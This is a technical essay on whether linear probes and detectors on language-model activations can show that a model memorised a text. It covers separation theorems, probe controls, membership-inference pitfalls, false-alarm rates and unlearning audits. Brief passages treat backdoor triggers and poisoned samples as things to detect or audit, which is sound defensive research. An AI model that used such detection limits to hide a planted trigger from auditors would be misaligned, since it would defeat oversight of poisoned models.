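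Even the clusters that the theorem allows need many dimensions. With α = 0.9, R = 0.1 and moderately concentrated centres, the theorem guarantees with 99% probability that one random cluster can be separated from 30 others in 50 dimensions, and from 92,600 others in 100 dimensions. It guarantees nothing in 25 dimensions. It also requires the cluster's centre to be random, so, like the theorem for points, it doesn't cover a deliberately chosen item.

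Context probably moves an activation much further in some directions than in others, so a ball is a poor model. Gorban and colleagues also treat elongated clusters, which can be as long as the whole dataset in a few directions if they are thin in the rest. The number of clusters they can separate still grows exponentially with the dimension, but slowly. Suppose there are 1,000 other clusters, the centres are uniform in the ball and α is 0.8. If each cluster has one long axis with a half-length of 1 and the half-lengths of its other axes are below 0.18, the estimate in their proof reaches 99% at about 690 dimensions. With ten long axes, it reaches 99% at about 8,100 dimensions. They describe these estimates as far from sharp.

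The direction of the long axis also matters. If a cluster stretches along the line from its centre to the overall mean and reaches the mean, no threshold on x can separate the cluster from the mean. This could happen if some contexts weakened the item's signal until its activation resembled that of average text. To exclude such cases, the theorem requires the centre's position to remain uncertain even when the cluster's shape and orientation are known.

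Text is likely to have clusters inside clusters. All records from one hospital template may form a cluster, with a smaller cluster for each record and, within that, a still smaller one for the record's contexts. Gorban and colleagues propose centring and whitening one cluster to reveal its internal structure, then repeating the process inside it. They stress that this picture is "not a theorem". A detector built this way needs an earlier stage that checks whether an input belongs to the outer cluster, because the inner coordinates are meaningful only there.

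They tested a two-stage design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. A network had learned nine of the categories, and the task was to predict its mistakes from its internal activations. They divided the activations of correctly classified images into clusters and built one Fisher discriminant for each. A dispatcher then sent each new image to the discriminant of its nearest cluster. With ten clusters and 20 principal components, the system caught roughly 70% of the network's mistakes on new images and raised false alarms on roughly 30% of its correct classifications. The network was wrong on 27% of test images, so fewer than half of the alarms would be correct. At the same error rates, almost all alarms would be false for an item that appears once in 100,000 inputs.

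When the same design had to recognise the tenth category, performance levelled off at about ten clusters. With 300 clusters, each discriminant had only about 170 images to learn from, and the system overfitted in 100 dimensions and its performance collapsed in 300 dimensions. One rare record would usually provide even fewer contexts to learn from.

### Learning from several contexts

In *Demystification of Few-shot and One-shot Learning*, Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2021) analyse a detector whose weight vector is the average x̄ of k examples. If the threshold is the lowest score among those examples, the detector fires on all of them and on every point in their convex hull. It may miss the same item in a new context if that point lies outside the hull.

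For new contexts they assume that the k activations are independent draws from a distribution inside a ball of radius v, with no small region holding too large a share of the probability. The unrelated inputs must meet a similar density condition. The condition on the item's spread and position is

Δ = |x̄| − √(v²/k + (k − 1)vδ/k) > 0.

Here |x̄| is the distance of the average from the overall mean, and the square root is a likely upper limit on the distance between the average and the cloud's true centre. The first term in the root shrinks as the number of examples grows. The second allows for deviations that happen to point the same way, where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. A smaller δ gives a larger Δ but makes the limit less certain to hold. For a single example the condition reduces to |x| > v, so the recorded activation's distance from the mean of all text must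 exceed the radius of its own cloud.

The theorem then gives a lower bound on the hit rate and an upper bound on the false-alarm rate for any threshold between max(0, Δ − v) and Δ. Suppose the item's cloud is a uniform ball of radius 0.5 whose centre is 0.8 from the mean, and unrelated activations are uniform in the unit ball. In 100 dimensions, one typical recording allows a threshold that guarantees a hit rate of at least 99% and a false-alarm rate of at most 0.4%. In 16 dimensions, guaranteeing the same hit rate raises the bound on the false-alarm rate to 43%.

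With ten recordings in 100 dimensions, the guarantee worsens to about 5% false alarms at the same hit rate. This happens even though the average of ten recordings is closer to the centre than a single recording is, because the proof has to allow for unfavourable alignments between every pair. The theorem therefore shows when learning from a few contexts can work, but its numbers can't be used to decide how many contexts to collect.

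The assumption of independent draws is also hard to meet. If all the recordings come from web pages, the theorem covers new web pages drawn in the same way, but not a chat conversation in which a user quotes the passage.

### Comparing two distributions

A detector's performance depends on both the item's cloud and the unrelated text, so no single dimension can summarise it. *Relative Intrinsic Dimensionality Is Intrinsic to Learning* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two uniform balls of radius 1. If their centres are at least 2 apart, a hyperplane separates them perfectly even in one dimension. If the balls overlap, high dimension helps only when the centres are far enough apart. In 4,096 dimensions, the best hyperplane is about 99.9% accurate when the centres are 0.1 apart but only 63% accurate at 0.01.

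A linear probe may well fail to tell near-copies apart in new contexts. If two patients' records differ in one digit, their average activations could differ by much less than each record's activations vary with context. A hyperplane could then separate the two activations originally sampled but distinguish new occurrences of the records little better than chance.

The relative intrinsic dimension of a distribution Y to another distribution X is the number n(Y, X) for which

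P((x − y, y − c) ≥ 0) = 2^(−(n(Y, X)+1)),

where y is a random draw from Y, x is a random draw from X and c is a chosen centre. If Y is the item's cloud, X is unrelated text and c is the overall mean, this is the false positive rate at α = 1 of a detector built from one random context. Replacing X with Y gives the detector's hit rate on other contexts. That rate is never above a half, and for a cloud of dimension 10 it is one in 2,048. Useful recall therefore requires a lower threshold.

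For any threshold, let p be the probability that a detector built from one random context fires on another context, and q the probability that it fires on unrelated text. A Fisher classifier that averages the scores from k contexts has a hit rate between p^k and 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a false positive rate between q^k and 1 − (1 − q)^k. For p = 0.9, q = 0.001 and ten contexts, the hit rate could be anywhere from 35% to almost 100%, and the false positive rate could be as high as 1%. These bounds link accuracy to separability, but we can't tell from them whether averaging is worth the effort.

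### Averaging, separate detectors and reading every token

Whether to average depends on the shape of the cloud. Suppose ten recorded contexts and any new one all have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, and unrelated text is uniformly distributed on a sphere in 16 dimensions. A detector built from one recording needs α = 0.5 to match a new context, and its false-match rate is 2%. Averaging the ten recordings cancels much of what is specific to each context. The average has a cosine of 0.67 with a new context, so α can rise to 0.67, which lowers the false-match rate to 0.15%. Ten separate detectors would each need α = 0.5, so together they could fire on up to 20% of unrelated inputs.

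The ranking reverses when the contexts fall into distinct groups, as they might if a passage appears in running text, in a table, in capital letters and inside computer code. Suppose the centres of these four groups are mutually perpendicular, and each member has a cosine of at least 0.8 with its own group's centre. The average of the four centres has a cosine of 0.5 with each, so its false-match rate is at least 2%, even before allowing for variation within the groups. Four separate detectors at α = 0.8 fire on at most 0.023% of unrelated inputs. With enough recordings, one can combine the two methods by grouping the contexts and averaging within each group.

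Neither method helps when the item's position is unknown. In that case, a monitor can score every token and keep the highest score, which detects any occurrence whose activation is close enough to a stored one. However, with four detectors at α = 0.8, the false-alarm rate for a 500-token document could reach 11.5%, about 500 times the rate for a single activation.

All these calculations count only false matches on unrelated text. Near-copies of the item appear in the same kinds of context and vary similarly, so a detector that accepts the item in more contexts will usually accept more near-copies too. Testing the detector therefore requires two sets of held-out documents, one with the item in new contexts and one with near-copies in those same contexts.

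## Why separating one item proves little

Even if a detector passes both tests, firing on the item in new contexts and ignoring the near-copies, this doesn't show that the model memorised the item. A detector built the same way would probably work equally well for an item the model never saw.

### A likelihood ratio close to one

Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it occurs more often when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If the hypothesis is that a model memorised an item, and the evidence is that a hyperplane separates the item's activation from a list of others, the likelihood ratio is

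P(separable, if the model memorised the item) / P(separable, if it did not).

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. If 99% of unseen items are separable, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the model had memorised the item should then raise that to at most 10.1%.

The central theorem, as Grechuk and colleagues state it, has conditions on the density of the random point, the threshold and the number of other points, but none on what the network was trained on. It would also apply to a network with random weights if its activations met those conditions. For activations on a sphere, every vector that differs from the others is separable, so the ratio is exactly 1 for any item without an exact duplicate on the list.

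The ratio could even be below 1. Models memorise text more readily when it appears many times in the training data, and frequently copied text also has many near-copies. If the comparison list contains some of these near-copies, a memorised item may be harder to separate than an obscure one.

The same objection applies to triggers. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" is such an odd phrase that it would probably produce an unusual activation in any language model, so a detector for it could work perfectly on a model with no backdoor.

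Some other property of the activation, such as its margin, might be evidence of memorisation. Suppose 30% of memorised items have a margin above some value, compared with 3% of similar unseen items. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and finding such a margin raises a 10% prior probability of memorisation to 53%. Researchers would have to measure both percentages, because the separation theorems provide neither.

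### Filters for known items

A publisher who wants to block a lyric, or a security team that wants to block a known trigger, needs a filter that detects when the item is present and doesn't need evidence that the model memorised it. The relevant likelihood ratio is the detector's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate, which is 900 for rates of 90% and 0.1%. The objection that separating one item proves little doesn't affect this ratio.

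This is close to the theorems' original use in error correctors, but the reply fails when someone uses the detector for a different purpose. If the publisher presented the detector's alarms in court as proof that the model contains the lyric, it would need to establish the attribution claim, and the likelihood ratio for that claim could still be close to 1.

### Cover's counting theorem

Training a probe on many examples doesn't automatically avoid the problem. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many ways of labelling a set of points a hyperplane can reproduce. N points have 2^N possible labellings into two classes. If the points are in general position, meaning that every subset of d or fewer is linearly independent, the number that a hyperplane through the origin can reproduce in d dimensions is

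C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)].

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. If a hyperplane that reproduces a labelling of the first N points can also pass through the new point, a slight shift puts that point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through the new point removes one dimension, so C(N, d − 1) labellings extend in two ways. Therefore C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1), and repeating this step gives the formula.

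A probe with an adjustable threshold has one more free parameter, so d + 1 replaces d in the formula. For four points in a plane, no three of them on a line, C(4, 3) = 14, so the probe can produce 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings put one diagonally opposite pair in one class and the remaining pair in the other.

When N is no greater than d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and C(N, d) = 2^N. A linear probe can therefore perfectly fit any of the 2^2000 possible labellings of 2,000 examples in general position in 4,096 coordinates. The same result follows from algebra, because fitting the labels means solving 2,000 independent linear equations with 4,096 unknown weights. Perfect training accuracy is guaranteed whether the labels mark memorised texts or record coin tosses, so it is not evidence of memorisation.

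A probe's ability to fit arbitrary labels drops abruptly as the number of examples grows. A hyperplane can fit about 98% of all labellings with 8,000 examples, exactly half when N = 2d, which is 8,192 examples here, and about 1% with 8,400.

A hyperplane can separate one point from the rest much more easily than it can fit a typical labelling. Gorban and Tyukin's calculation uses 2.7 million points in 100 dimensions, far above the limit of 200, so a hyperplane can fit almost none of the possible labellings. But it can very likely fit each of the 2.7 million labellings that separate one point from the rest.

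Cover also asked when the training examples determine the label of a new point. The label is ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both fit the training examples perfectly put the point in different classes. If all separable labellings are equally likely, the probability of ambiguity is C(N, d)/C(N, d + 1) for probes with a threshold. With 2,000 examples in 4,096 coordinates, this probability is exactly 1, so every new point in general position is ambiguous. With 12,288 examples, three times the number of coordinates, about half of new points would still be ambiguous.

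The calculation leaves out two things that help real probes. Examples of the same class may cluster together, and training methods tend to put the hyperplane midway between the classes. A probe with far more weights than examples can therefore generalise well, but only tests on new data can show that it does.

Activations may not be in general position, because they may vary in fewer directions than they have coordinates. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes that the count still holds inside a flat subspace if one uses the subspace's dimension. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend the count to curved data. They divide the data into pieces and find how many dimensions each piece spans. Half of the labellings still fit when the number of examples is twice the smallest of these dimensions.

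A curved set can span many more dimensions than a nearest-neighbour estimate suggests. The curve with coordinates cos t, sin t, and so on up to cos 500t, sin 500t has a nearest-neighbour dimension of 1, but a linear probe can fit every labelling of any 1,001 points on it. Estimates of about 20 dimensions for language model activations therefore don't rule out a probe fitting random labels.

### Controls that restore meaning

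A shuffled-label control shows how much of a probe's accuracy comes from fitting capacity alone. The researcher assigns the labels at random, trains the same probe on them and compares its accuracy with that of the probe trained on the real labels. Both probes may reach 100% on the training examples. On new examples, the control should fall to chance, and if the real probe stays above chance, it has learned something that generalises.

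For a single-item detector, shuffling the labels only moves the one positive label to another item. The separation theorems imply that the new detector will almost always separate its item too, so this control does as well as the original. This is an experimental version of the likelihood-ratio objection.

Shuffling the labels can't show what a generalising probe has learned. If all the memorised texts are from 2015 and all the unseen ones from 2024, a probe that detects dates will easily pass a shuffled-label control, because the shuffled labels no longer match the dates. Rupa and Andy found that the control stayed near 50% while a probe trained to distinguish two sets of unmemorised paraphrases reached 70% to 80% on two models.

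In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a harder control by assigning a random label to each word type, so that every occurrence of a word has the same label. A probe can succeed on new sentences by learning each word's label, even though the labels have no linguistic meaning. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. For part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

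Researchers have since adapted the idea to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to distinguish internal states that lead to success from those that lead to failure. Since success rates vary with a state's position in the chain of reasoning, a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes did better than this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. (AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

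An auditor could build a control for a memorisation probe by shuffling labels only among texts from the same year and source. Any remaining accuracy would show how much year and source contribute. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a control that shuffles labels between whole sequences instead of single positions. On a bracket-matching task, the control's accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the 24.2% baseline, while the real probes reached 100%.

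A weakness of selectivity is that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran control tasks on a model with random weights and found that control accuracy dropped substantially. If a model clearly represents word identity, the control task is easier and selectivity is lower, even if the property of interest is also present.

A probe meant to detect memorisation in general has to be tested on items that were not in its training data. If recordings of one lyric in 100 contexts are split between training and test data, the probe can pass by detecting that lyric. All recordings of an item, including close variants, therefore have to be on the same side of the split. The layer also has to be chosen using data separate from the test data. With 50 seen and 50 unseen test texts, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.06,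 so the best of 30 layers could reach 0.6 by luck.

The unseen items must also match the seen ones in topic, date and style. This is easy for a canary with random digits, because every other number of the same length was equally likely to be planted. An auditor can build detectors for the planted sentence and 999 alternatives, then rank them by a score chosen in advance, such as the margin. If the model learned nothing about the canary, the planted sentence has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first. A published lyric has no comparable set of alternatives, so the auditor must judge which items match it.

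The most direct control is a second model trained on everything except the item. For a backdoor, this model would train without the poisoned samples. Separately trained models use different internal coordinates, so the auditor has to build a separate detector for each model and compare how well the detectors work.

Training a large model twice is expensive, but copies saved partway through one run can serve a similar purpose. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares text that a model was trained on before a given copy was saved with text used only afterwards. If the training order is random, the two sets come from the same distribution. The benchmark includes models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and the approach works for any open model with public training data and intermediate copies.

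### Tests that detected dates and wording

Research on membership inference shows the problem with unmatched controls. A membership test tries to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data. For models trained on web data, researchers often have to collect the unseen texts afterwards. These can differ from the seen texts in ways unrelated to training, so a test can separate the two groups without detecting membership.

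In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested eight such datasets with "blind" methods, which don't use the model. A blind method beat the best published test on all eight. Five of the comparisons use the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

| Dataset | False positive rate | Best published test | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
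| WikiMIA (Wikipedia event pages) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg (books) | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Preprints, all earlier months against one month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Preprints, one month against the next | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |

WikiMIA's seen texts date from before 2017 and its unseen texts from after 2023. Checking whether the latest date in a text was before 2023 identified 52.3% of the seen texts at a 5% false positive rate, which beats the published test. The 94.7% came from a classifier that used only the words in each text. For the first preprint dataset, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was in the training data if it cited nothing from 2022 or later.

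Narrowing the gap to one month reduced the problem but did not remove it. Preprints from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker for a conference with a deadline that month. In LAION-MI, the captions were matched so that the two sets were hard to tell apart on average, but unusual captions still revealed membership, some of them through a single Russian letter. *SoK* (2024) found strong differences between seen and unseen texts in all six datasets it examined, using a classifier based only on word counts.

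A true positive rate of 43.2% at a false positive rate of 5% gives a likelihood ratio of 8.6, but these results show that the ratio compares old seen texts with new unseen ones. An auditor usually needs to compare seen and unseen texts of the same age, and for those the ratio could be 1.

Tests that use activations have the same problem. In *LUMIA*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the average activation of each text. They call the probes linear, but the probes are small neural networks. On WikiMIA, the probes reached an AUC of 0.99, but simple text-only rules reached 0.987. The gap was much larger on the preprint dataset that compares all earlier months with a single later one, where the probes reached 0.93 and the rules 0.684. Even this doesn't establish memorisation, because activations contain much more information about a text than simple rules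 can extract, including clues to its date. A fairer baseline would be a probe on a similar model trained on neither set.

In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used linear probes with a blind baseline and a shuffled-label control. On a harder version of WikiMIA that still splits texts by date, their best AUC was 0.78, well above the blind baseline. On two sets of chat data from another model's later training, where the unseen examples were held out rather than newer, the best AUCs were 0.553 and 0.605. The signal was weak without the date split, but the model and type of text also differed, so dates may not explain the whole gap.

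*OLMo-Detect* measures the effect of matching more directly. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched seen and unseen texts on wording, and on quality and date where these applied, until a blind classifier averaged an AUC of 0.50. The best of 18 membership tests then reached only 0.68. When they chose the seen texts without matching, AUCs changed by up to 0.42. On one collection of mathematical web pages, a test based on the model's predicted probabilities gained 0.29 in AUC, while another, which adjusts for the text's compressibility, lost 0.31. A poorly matched comparison can therefore hide a real signal as well as create a false one.

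Some real signals remained after the matching. For a set of school mathematics problems, the better tests had an average AUC of 0.88. These tests use model outputs, so their results don't limit what a probe on activations could achieve, but they show that detectability varies greatly with the type of text and that an average over many texts is a poor guide to one record.

Overlap between texts also makes membership hard to test. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that membership tests may do badly partly because seen and unseen texts are so similar that the distinction becomes fuzzy. For example, a news report may be absent from the training data while a hundred articles that quote it are present. Shi and colleagues dealt with this by keeping an unseen text only if fewer than 20% of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. Someone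 investigating a single record doesn't have the option of discarding it for too much overlap.

### Rare items and many inputs

A filter for a known item avoids all these attribution problems, but it can still raise false alarms. Sutton and colleagues measured an average false positive rate of 0.000155 for Mamba. At that rate, a detector running on a billion inputs a day would raise about 155,000 false alarms. At one minute each, reviewing them would take more than 300 people working eight-hour days. This assumes that the rate is per input. If it were per token, and a typical input had 500 tokens with independent errors, the detector would wrongly flag about 75 million inputs a day.

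A test with no false alarms only puts an upper bound on the true rate. If the true rate is q, the probability of no false alarms in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. The Llama test had no false alarms on 9,710 documents, so the 95% upper bound is about 0.0003. At a billion inputs a day, that allows up to roughly 309,000 false alarms a day, about twice the number for Mamba. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million independent inputs without a false alarm, and those inputs must resemble the ones the detector will process in use.

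The number of real alarms depends on how common the item is. The next table assumes a billion inputs, a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.000155.

| Inputs containing the item | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 900,000 | 155,000 | 85% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,000 | 155,000 | 5.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90 | 155,000 | 0.06% |

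The likelihood ratio is about 5,800 in every row. At that ratio, half of the alarms are correct when about one input in 5,800 contains the item, and the share of correct alarms falls quickly as the item becomes rarer. If one input in 10 million contains the item, the false positive rate would have to be 9 in 100 million for half of the alarms to be correct. Confirming a rate that low would take about 33 million clean test inputs.

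A noisy detector can still be usable if a second program compares each flagged input with the item, which the owner has. If that program wrongly accepted one false alarm in 1,000 and kept every correct detection, the last row would have 155 false alarms and 90 correct detections. The real result would probably be worse, because inputs that set off the detector are more likely than average to resemble the item.

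False alarms also add up across detectors. A company that protects 10,000 records with a separate detector for each, all with a false-alarm rate of 0.000155, would get an average of 1.55 false alarms per input. If the detectors' errors were independent, 79% of inputs would set off at least one, but if they all fired on the same inputs, only 0.0155% would. The company can't tell from the individual rates where its detectors fall between these extremes, so it has to test them together. The sets of 10,000 that Sutton and colleagues tested produced far fewer false alarms than independent errors at the Mamba rate would, but the test inputs were mostly short prompts unrelated to the stored ones.

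Testing the detectors together also takes much less data. To keep the combined rate below one in a million by limiting each detector separately, the company would need to show that each one's rate is below one in 10 billion, which would take about 30 billion clean inputs. Running all 10,000 detectors on three million clean inputs without an alarm would support the same combined limit.

Audits for memorisation can also flag more records wrongly than correctly when the model trained on few of them. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 records, of which the model trained on 100, using a test with the published WikiMIA true-positive rate of 43.2% and false-positive rate of 5%. Even if those rates held for matched texts, the test would flag about 43 records correctly and 495 wrongly.

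## Probes for memorised training items

A single-item detector recognises one particular lyric, while a shared-direction probe recognises when a model is reciting any memorised text. A membership test checks only whether a text was in the training data, which can be true even if the model can't recite it. Almost every published study trains one probe on many texts, so its results apply to recitation or membership in general rather than to any particular lyric.

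### A neuron that responds to recitation

Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of recitation in Pythia 1B, an open model with public training data. Slonski collected 100 texts that the model continued with very high confidence, such as speeches, Bible passages, licences and nursery rhymes, and paired each with an unmemorised text of similar style. This gave 10,000 hand-labelled tokens, half of them memorised. Each neuron outputs one number per token, and Slonski ranked neurons by the distance between their average outputs for the two groups, relative to the spread within the groups. The output of the best neuron in layer 10 separated memorised from unmemorised tokens with 99% accuracy.

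This neuron responds to speeches and licences alike, so it can't identify a particular text. The evidence is also weak for a sample of 10,000 tokens, because tokens from one speech are not independent and Slonski picked the best of thousands of neurons.

Slonski then used another neuron in the same layer to label a large collection of web text, keeping only runs of at least ten tokens that were all on the same side of the neuron's threshold. Probes trained on a million tokens of each kind reached 99.9% accuracy. Since the labels came from a neuron, this result mostly shows that a probe can reproduce the neuron's output in clear cases. A smaller test, using memorised and unmemorised texts from the same kinds of source, is better evidence. In that test, a two-layer probe, which is not linear, stayed close to 100% accuracy.

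Slonski read 1,000 sequences that the probe labelled as memorised although the model predicted them badly on average. About 79% were memorised templates with a few unpredictable words, such as a company's name. Another 18% were calls to action ("Click here to...") and short disclaimers, which Slonski does not count as truly memorised. Because the sample includes only poorly predicted sequences, these percentages don't give the probe's overall false positive rate, but the 18% do illustrate the kinds of unmemorised text that the probe mislabels.

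The preceding text also affects the score. On a scale from 0 to 100, the opening of an unmemorised speech scored 0.2 in layer 9 and 0 in layer 15. After five memorised speeches, the same opening scored 52 and 25, although the model's predictions hardly changed. A memorised speech in the middle of an unrelated book still scored 90 in layer 15, compared with 99 on its own. When it followed five exact copies of itself, it scored only 41, probably because the model was then copying from the context instead of recalling. So the probe still detects an item after unrelated text, but can miss one that the user has just pasted in.

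### A probe tested on texts it never trained on

Rupa and Andy found that a probe for a single string merely detects its tokens, and they designed a test that a probe can't pass by detecting tokens.

1. Choose texts to which the model assigns high probability, such as the MIT software licence and "lorem ipsum", and write an unmemorised paraphrase of each.
2. Put each text after 24 neutral openings and record the activation at its last token, at every depth.
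3. Train a linear probe to separate memorised texts from paraphrases, leaving out one pair.
4. Test the probe on that pair, then repeat the process for every other pair.

They ran the same procedure on two sets of unmemorised paraphrases and subtracted its accuracy. The remaining gap is their measure of memorisation.

| Model | Parameters | Text pairs | Average gap | Largest gap at any depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
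| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 8 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 7 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.24 billion | 5 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

At the last layer of Pythia-70M, the probe classified 99% of the held-out examples correctly. The paraphrase control reached 46% and the shuffled-label control 55%. In Pythia models of four sizes, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the average gap with seven fixed pairs was 0.27 to 0.33. Rupa and Andy report that these gaps are five to eight standard deviations above the shuffled-label control. But that standard deviation measures how much the control varies between layers of one model, so it doesn't show how much the result would change with seven other texts.

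In a larger test, Rupa and Andy scored 4,000 documents from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, by how often the model's top guess for the next token was right. They treated the 30 highest-scoring documents, which averaged 98%, as memorised, and took controls from the bottom of the ranking, which averaged 35%. The probe's accuracy on held-out documents peaked at 96.5%, which was 10.5 standard deviations above the average of 55.6% over 200 random relabellings. Of the 30 memorised documents, 28 came from the code-sharing site GitHub.

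In this test, the probe distinguished text that the model predicts almost perfectly from text that it predicts poorly. Both groups came from the training data, so the probe didn't distinguish seen from unseen text. Repetitive code can be easy to predict without being memorised, so some of the well-predicted text may not be memorised.

### What transfer shows

The separation theorems do not predict that a probe will transfer to new texts. Suppose each memorised text's activation differs from its control's by a vector of length 1, with its own random direction in 1,000 dimensions. A hyperplane could easily separate any one of these texts from the rest, but a probe trained on 29 of them would do no better than chance on a 30th text, because its weights would contain no information about the new direction.

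If every difference also contains the same small vector, of length 0.1, a probe that uses the average of 29 differences as its weights will score the memorised text above its control in about 93% of new pairs. Averaging shrinks the random parts but not the shared part. Transfer to new pairs is therefore evidence of a shared direction, though that direction can be weak. Here it contributes about 1% of the squared length of each difference.

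The averaging that lets a probe transfer also removes what distinguishes one text from another. A high score doesn't show whether the model is reproducing the MIT licence or "lorem ipsum", so identifying the text requires comparing the model's output with candidate texts.

Someone who already holds an item can still run it through the model and use a shared-direction probe to check whether its score is typical of memorised text. This tests the attribution claim for one item, but its reliability depends on how often the probe misclassifies similar texts that the model never memorised. Rupa and Andy found that the GPT-2 Medium probe classified 14.9% of 19 unmemorised legal passages as memorised. At that rate, if one legal passage in 100 were memorised and the probe caught every one, about 6% of the passages it flagged would be memorised.

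It is also unclear what property the direction represents. The paraphrase of the MIT licence replaces "Permission is hereby granted" with "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". A probe could learn to tell natural originals from awkward edits, and a comparison between two sets of edits would not reveal this. In Pythia-70M with random weights, which can't have memorised anything, the average gap was still 0.19, compared with 0.32 in the trained model. The two models differed most clearly in the deeper layers. The random model's gap fell to −0.04 by the last layer, while the trained model's gap peaked at 0.64 in the fourth layer and was still 0.24 in the last. In another control, Rupa and Andy gave memorised and unmemorised continuations the same opening and matched their vocabulary, and accuracy fell to between 59% and 73%.

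The GPT-2 Medium probe also labelled as memorised a set of code snippets that Rupa and Andy had included as unmemorised controls. Several turned out to have high probability under the model, so Rupa and Andy count these as correct detections. However, a probe that detects predictable text would also be expected to flag them.

### Removing the direction, and removing the memory

If the shared direction caused recitation, removing it should stop the model from reciting. Rupa and Andy removed it from Pythia-70M's fourth-layer activations. The gap at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the probability of each token in the memorised texts fell by only 5% to 11%, and the model kept reciting them. Later layers partly restored the signal.

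Slonski reports that subtracting probe directions did suppress recitation in Pythia 1B, while other predictions stayed intact. A genetic algorithm had searched across layers and parts of the model for subtraction strengths that would produce this result, whereas Rupa and Andy removed one direction at one depth. The two findings are compatible if recall uses many directions and any one probe finds only some of them.

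Rupa and Andy also used published unlearning methods to make models stop reciting memorised texts. On Pythia-70M, the probe classified 13 of 14 held-out texts correctly before unlearning and 12 or 13 after each of four methods. Two of the methods had made the memorised texts far less probable, so the probe isn't just measuring the model's confidence in its output. But with only 14 texts, the best score over the second to sixth layers reaches 13 at least one time in 20 even when the labels are random. A probe that detects awkward paraphrases rather than memorisation would also keep working after unlearning, because the texts haven't changed.

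A small transformer with nine planted secrets provides a better comparison. The probe classified every held-out secret correctly in the model that had memorised them, but its accuracy was only 66% at the best depth in a model that had not. Rupa and Andy then trained the memorising model to imitate the other one until it stopped producing the secrets, and the probe still scored 92%. The texts were the same throughout, so this is their best evidence that memorisation leaves a trace that output tests don't detect.

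Anyone who audits unlearning this way also has to check for reversed labels. After erasure with Rupa and Andy's own method, a probe at the last layer misclassified every held-out text. Swapping the two labels turns its 0% accuracy into 100%, so the 0% doesn't show that the erasure succeeded.

### When the model learned something

The cleanest evidence that training leaves a linearly readable trace comes from fine-tuning. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random strings and wrote questions and answers about them. They split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another. They then tested whether a linear probe could distinguish people in the first group from people in the last, using activations from a question format new to the model.

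The probe was right more than 90% of the time on people it hadn't trained on, though the language model had trained on all of them. It did worse on adjacent stages. The names were random strings, so the text contained no clue to the stage, and three controls confirm this. Accuracy was 50% with shuffled labels, with a model that had no fine-tuning, and with a model fine-tuned on all six groups mixed together. Matching the two groups on measures of the model's confidence and activation size made little difference at most token positions.

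The direction seems to reflect how recently and how much the model trained on a person. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues retrained the model on an earlier group, that group's average activation moved to the "most recent" end. Activations for people the model had never seen were at the opposite end. Thirty further passes over the mixed data reduced the probe's accuracy to about 63%, still above chance.

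The model's activations carried a much weaker trace of individual training examples than of the people it had learned about. In a second experiment, every person appeared in both of two training stages, but with different questions. A probe correctly identified the stage in which the model had trained on a specific question only about 60% of the time, and this signal disappeared after mixed training. If errors are equally common in both directions, 90% accuracy gives a likelihood ratio of 9, which would raise a 10% prior to 50%. At 60% accuracy, the ratio is 1.5 and the same prior rises only to 14%.

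### Do single items have directions of their own?

A single-item detector would be better evidence of memorisation if the model stored each item along its own direction, as some toy models do. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan and colleagues (2023) trained very small networks to compress inputs with many features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. Networks trained on few examples gave individual examples their own directions, while those trained on many represented the features that the examples had in common. In a network trained on few examples, a detector built from one of them would pick out something the network had stored. Language models train on far more text than they could store this way, so at most a small part of it could have such directions.

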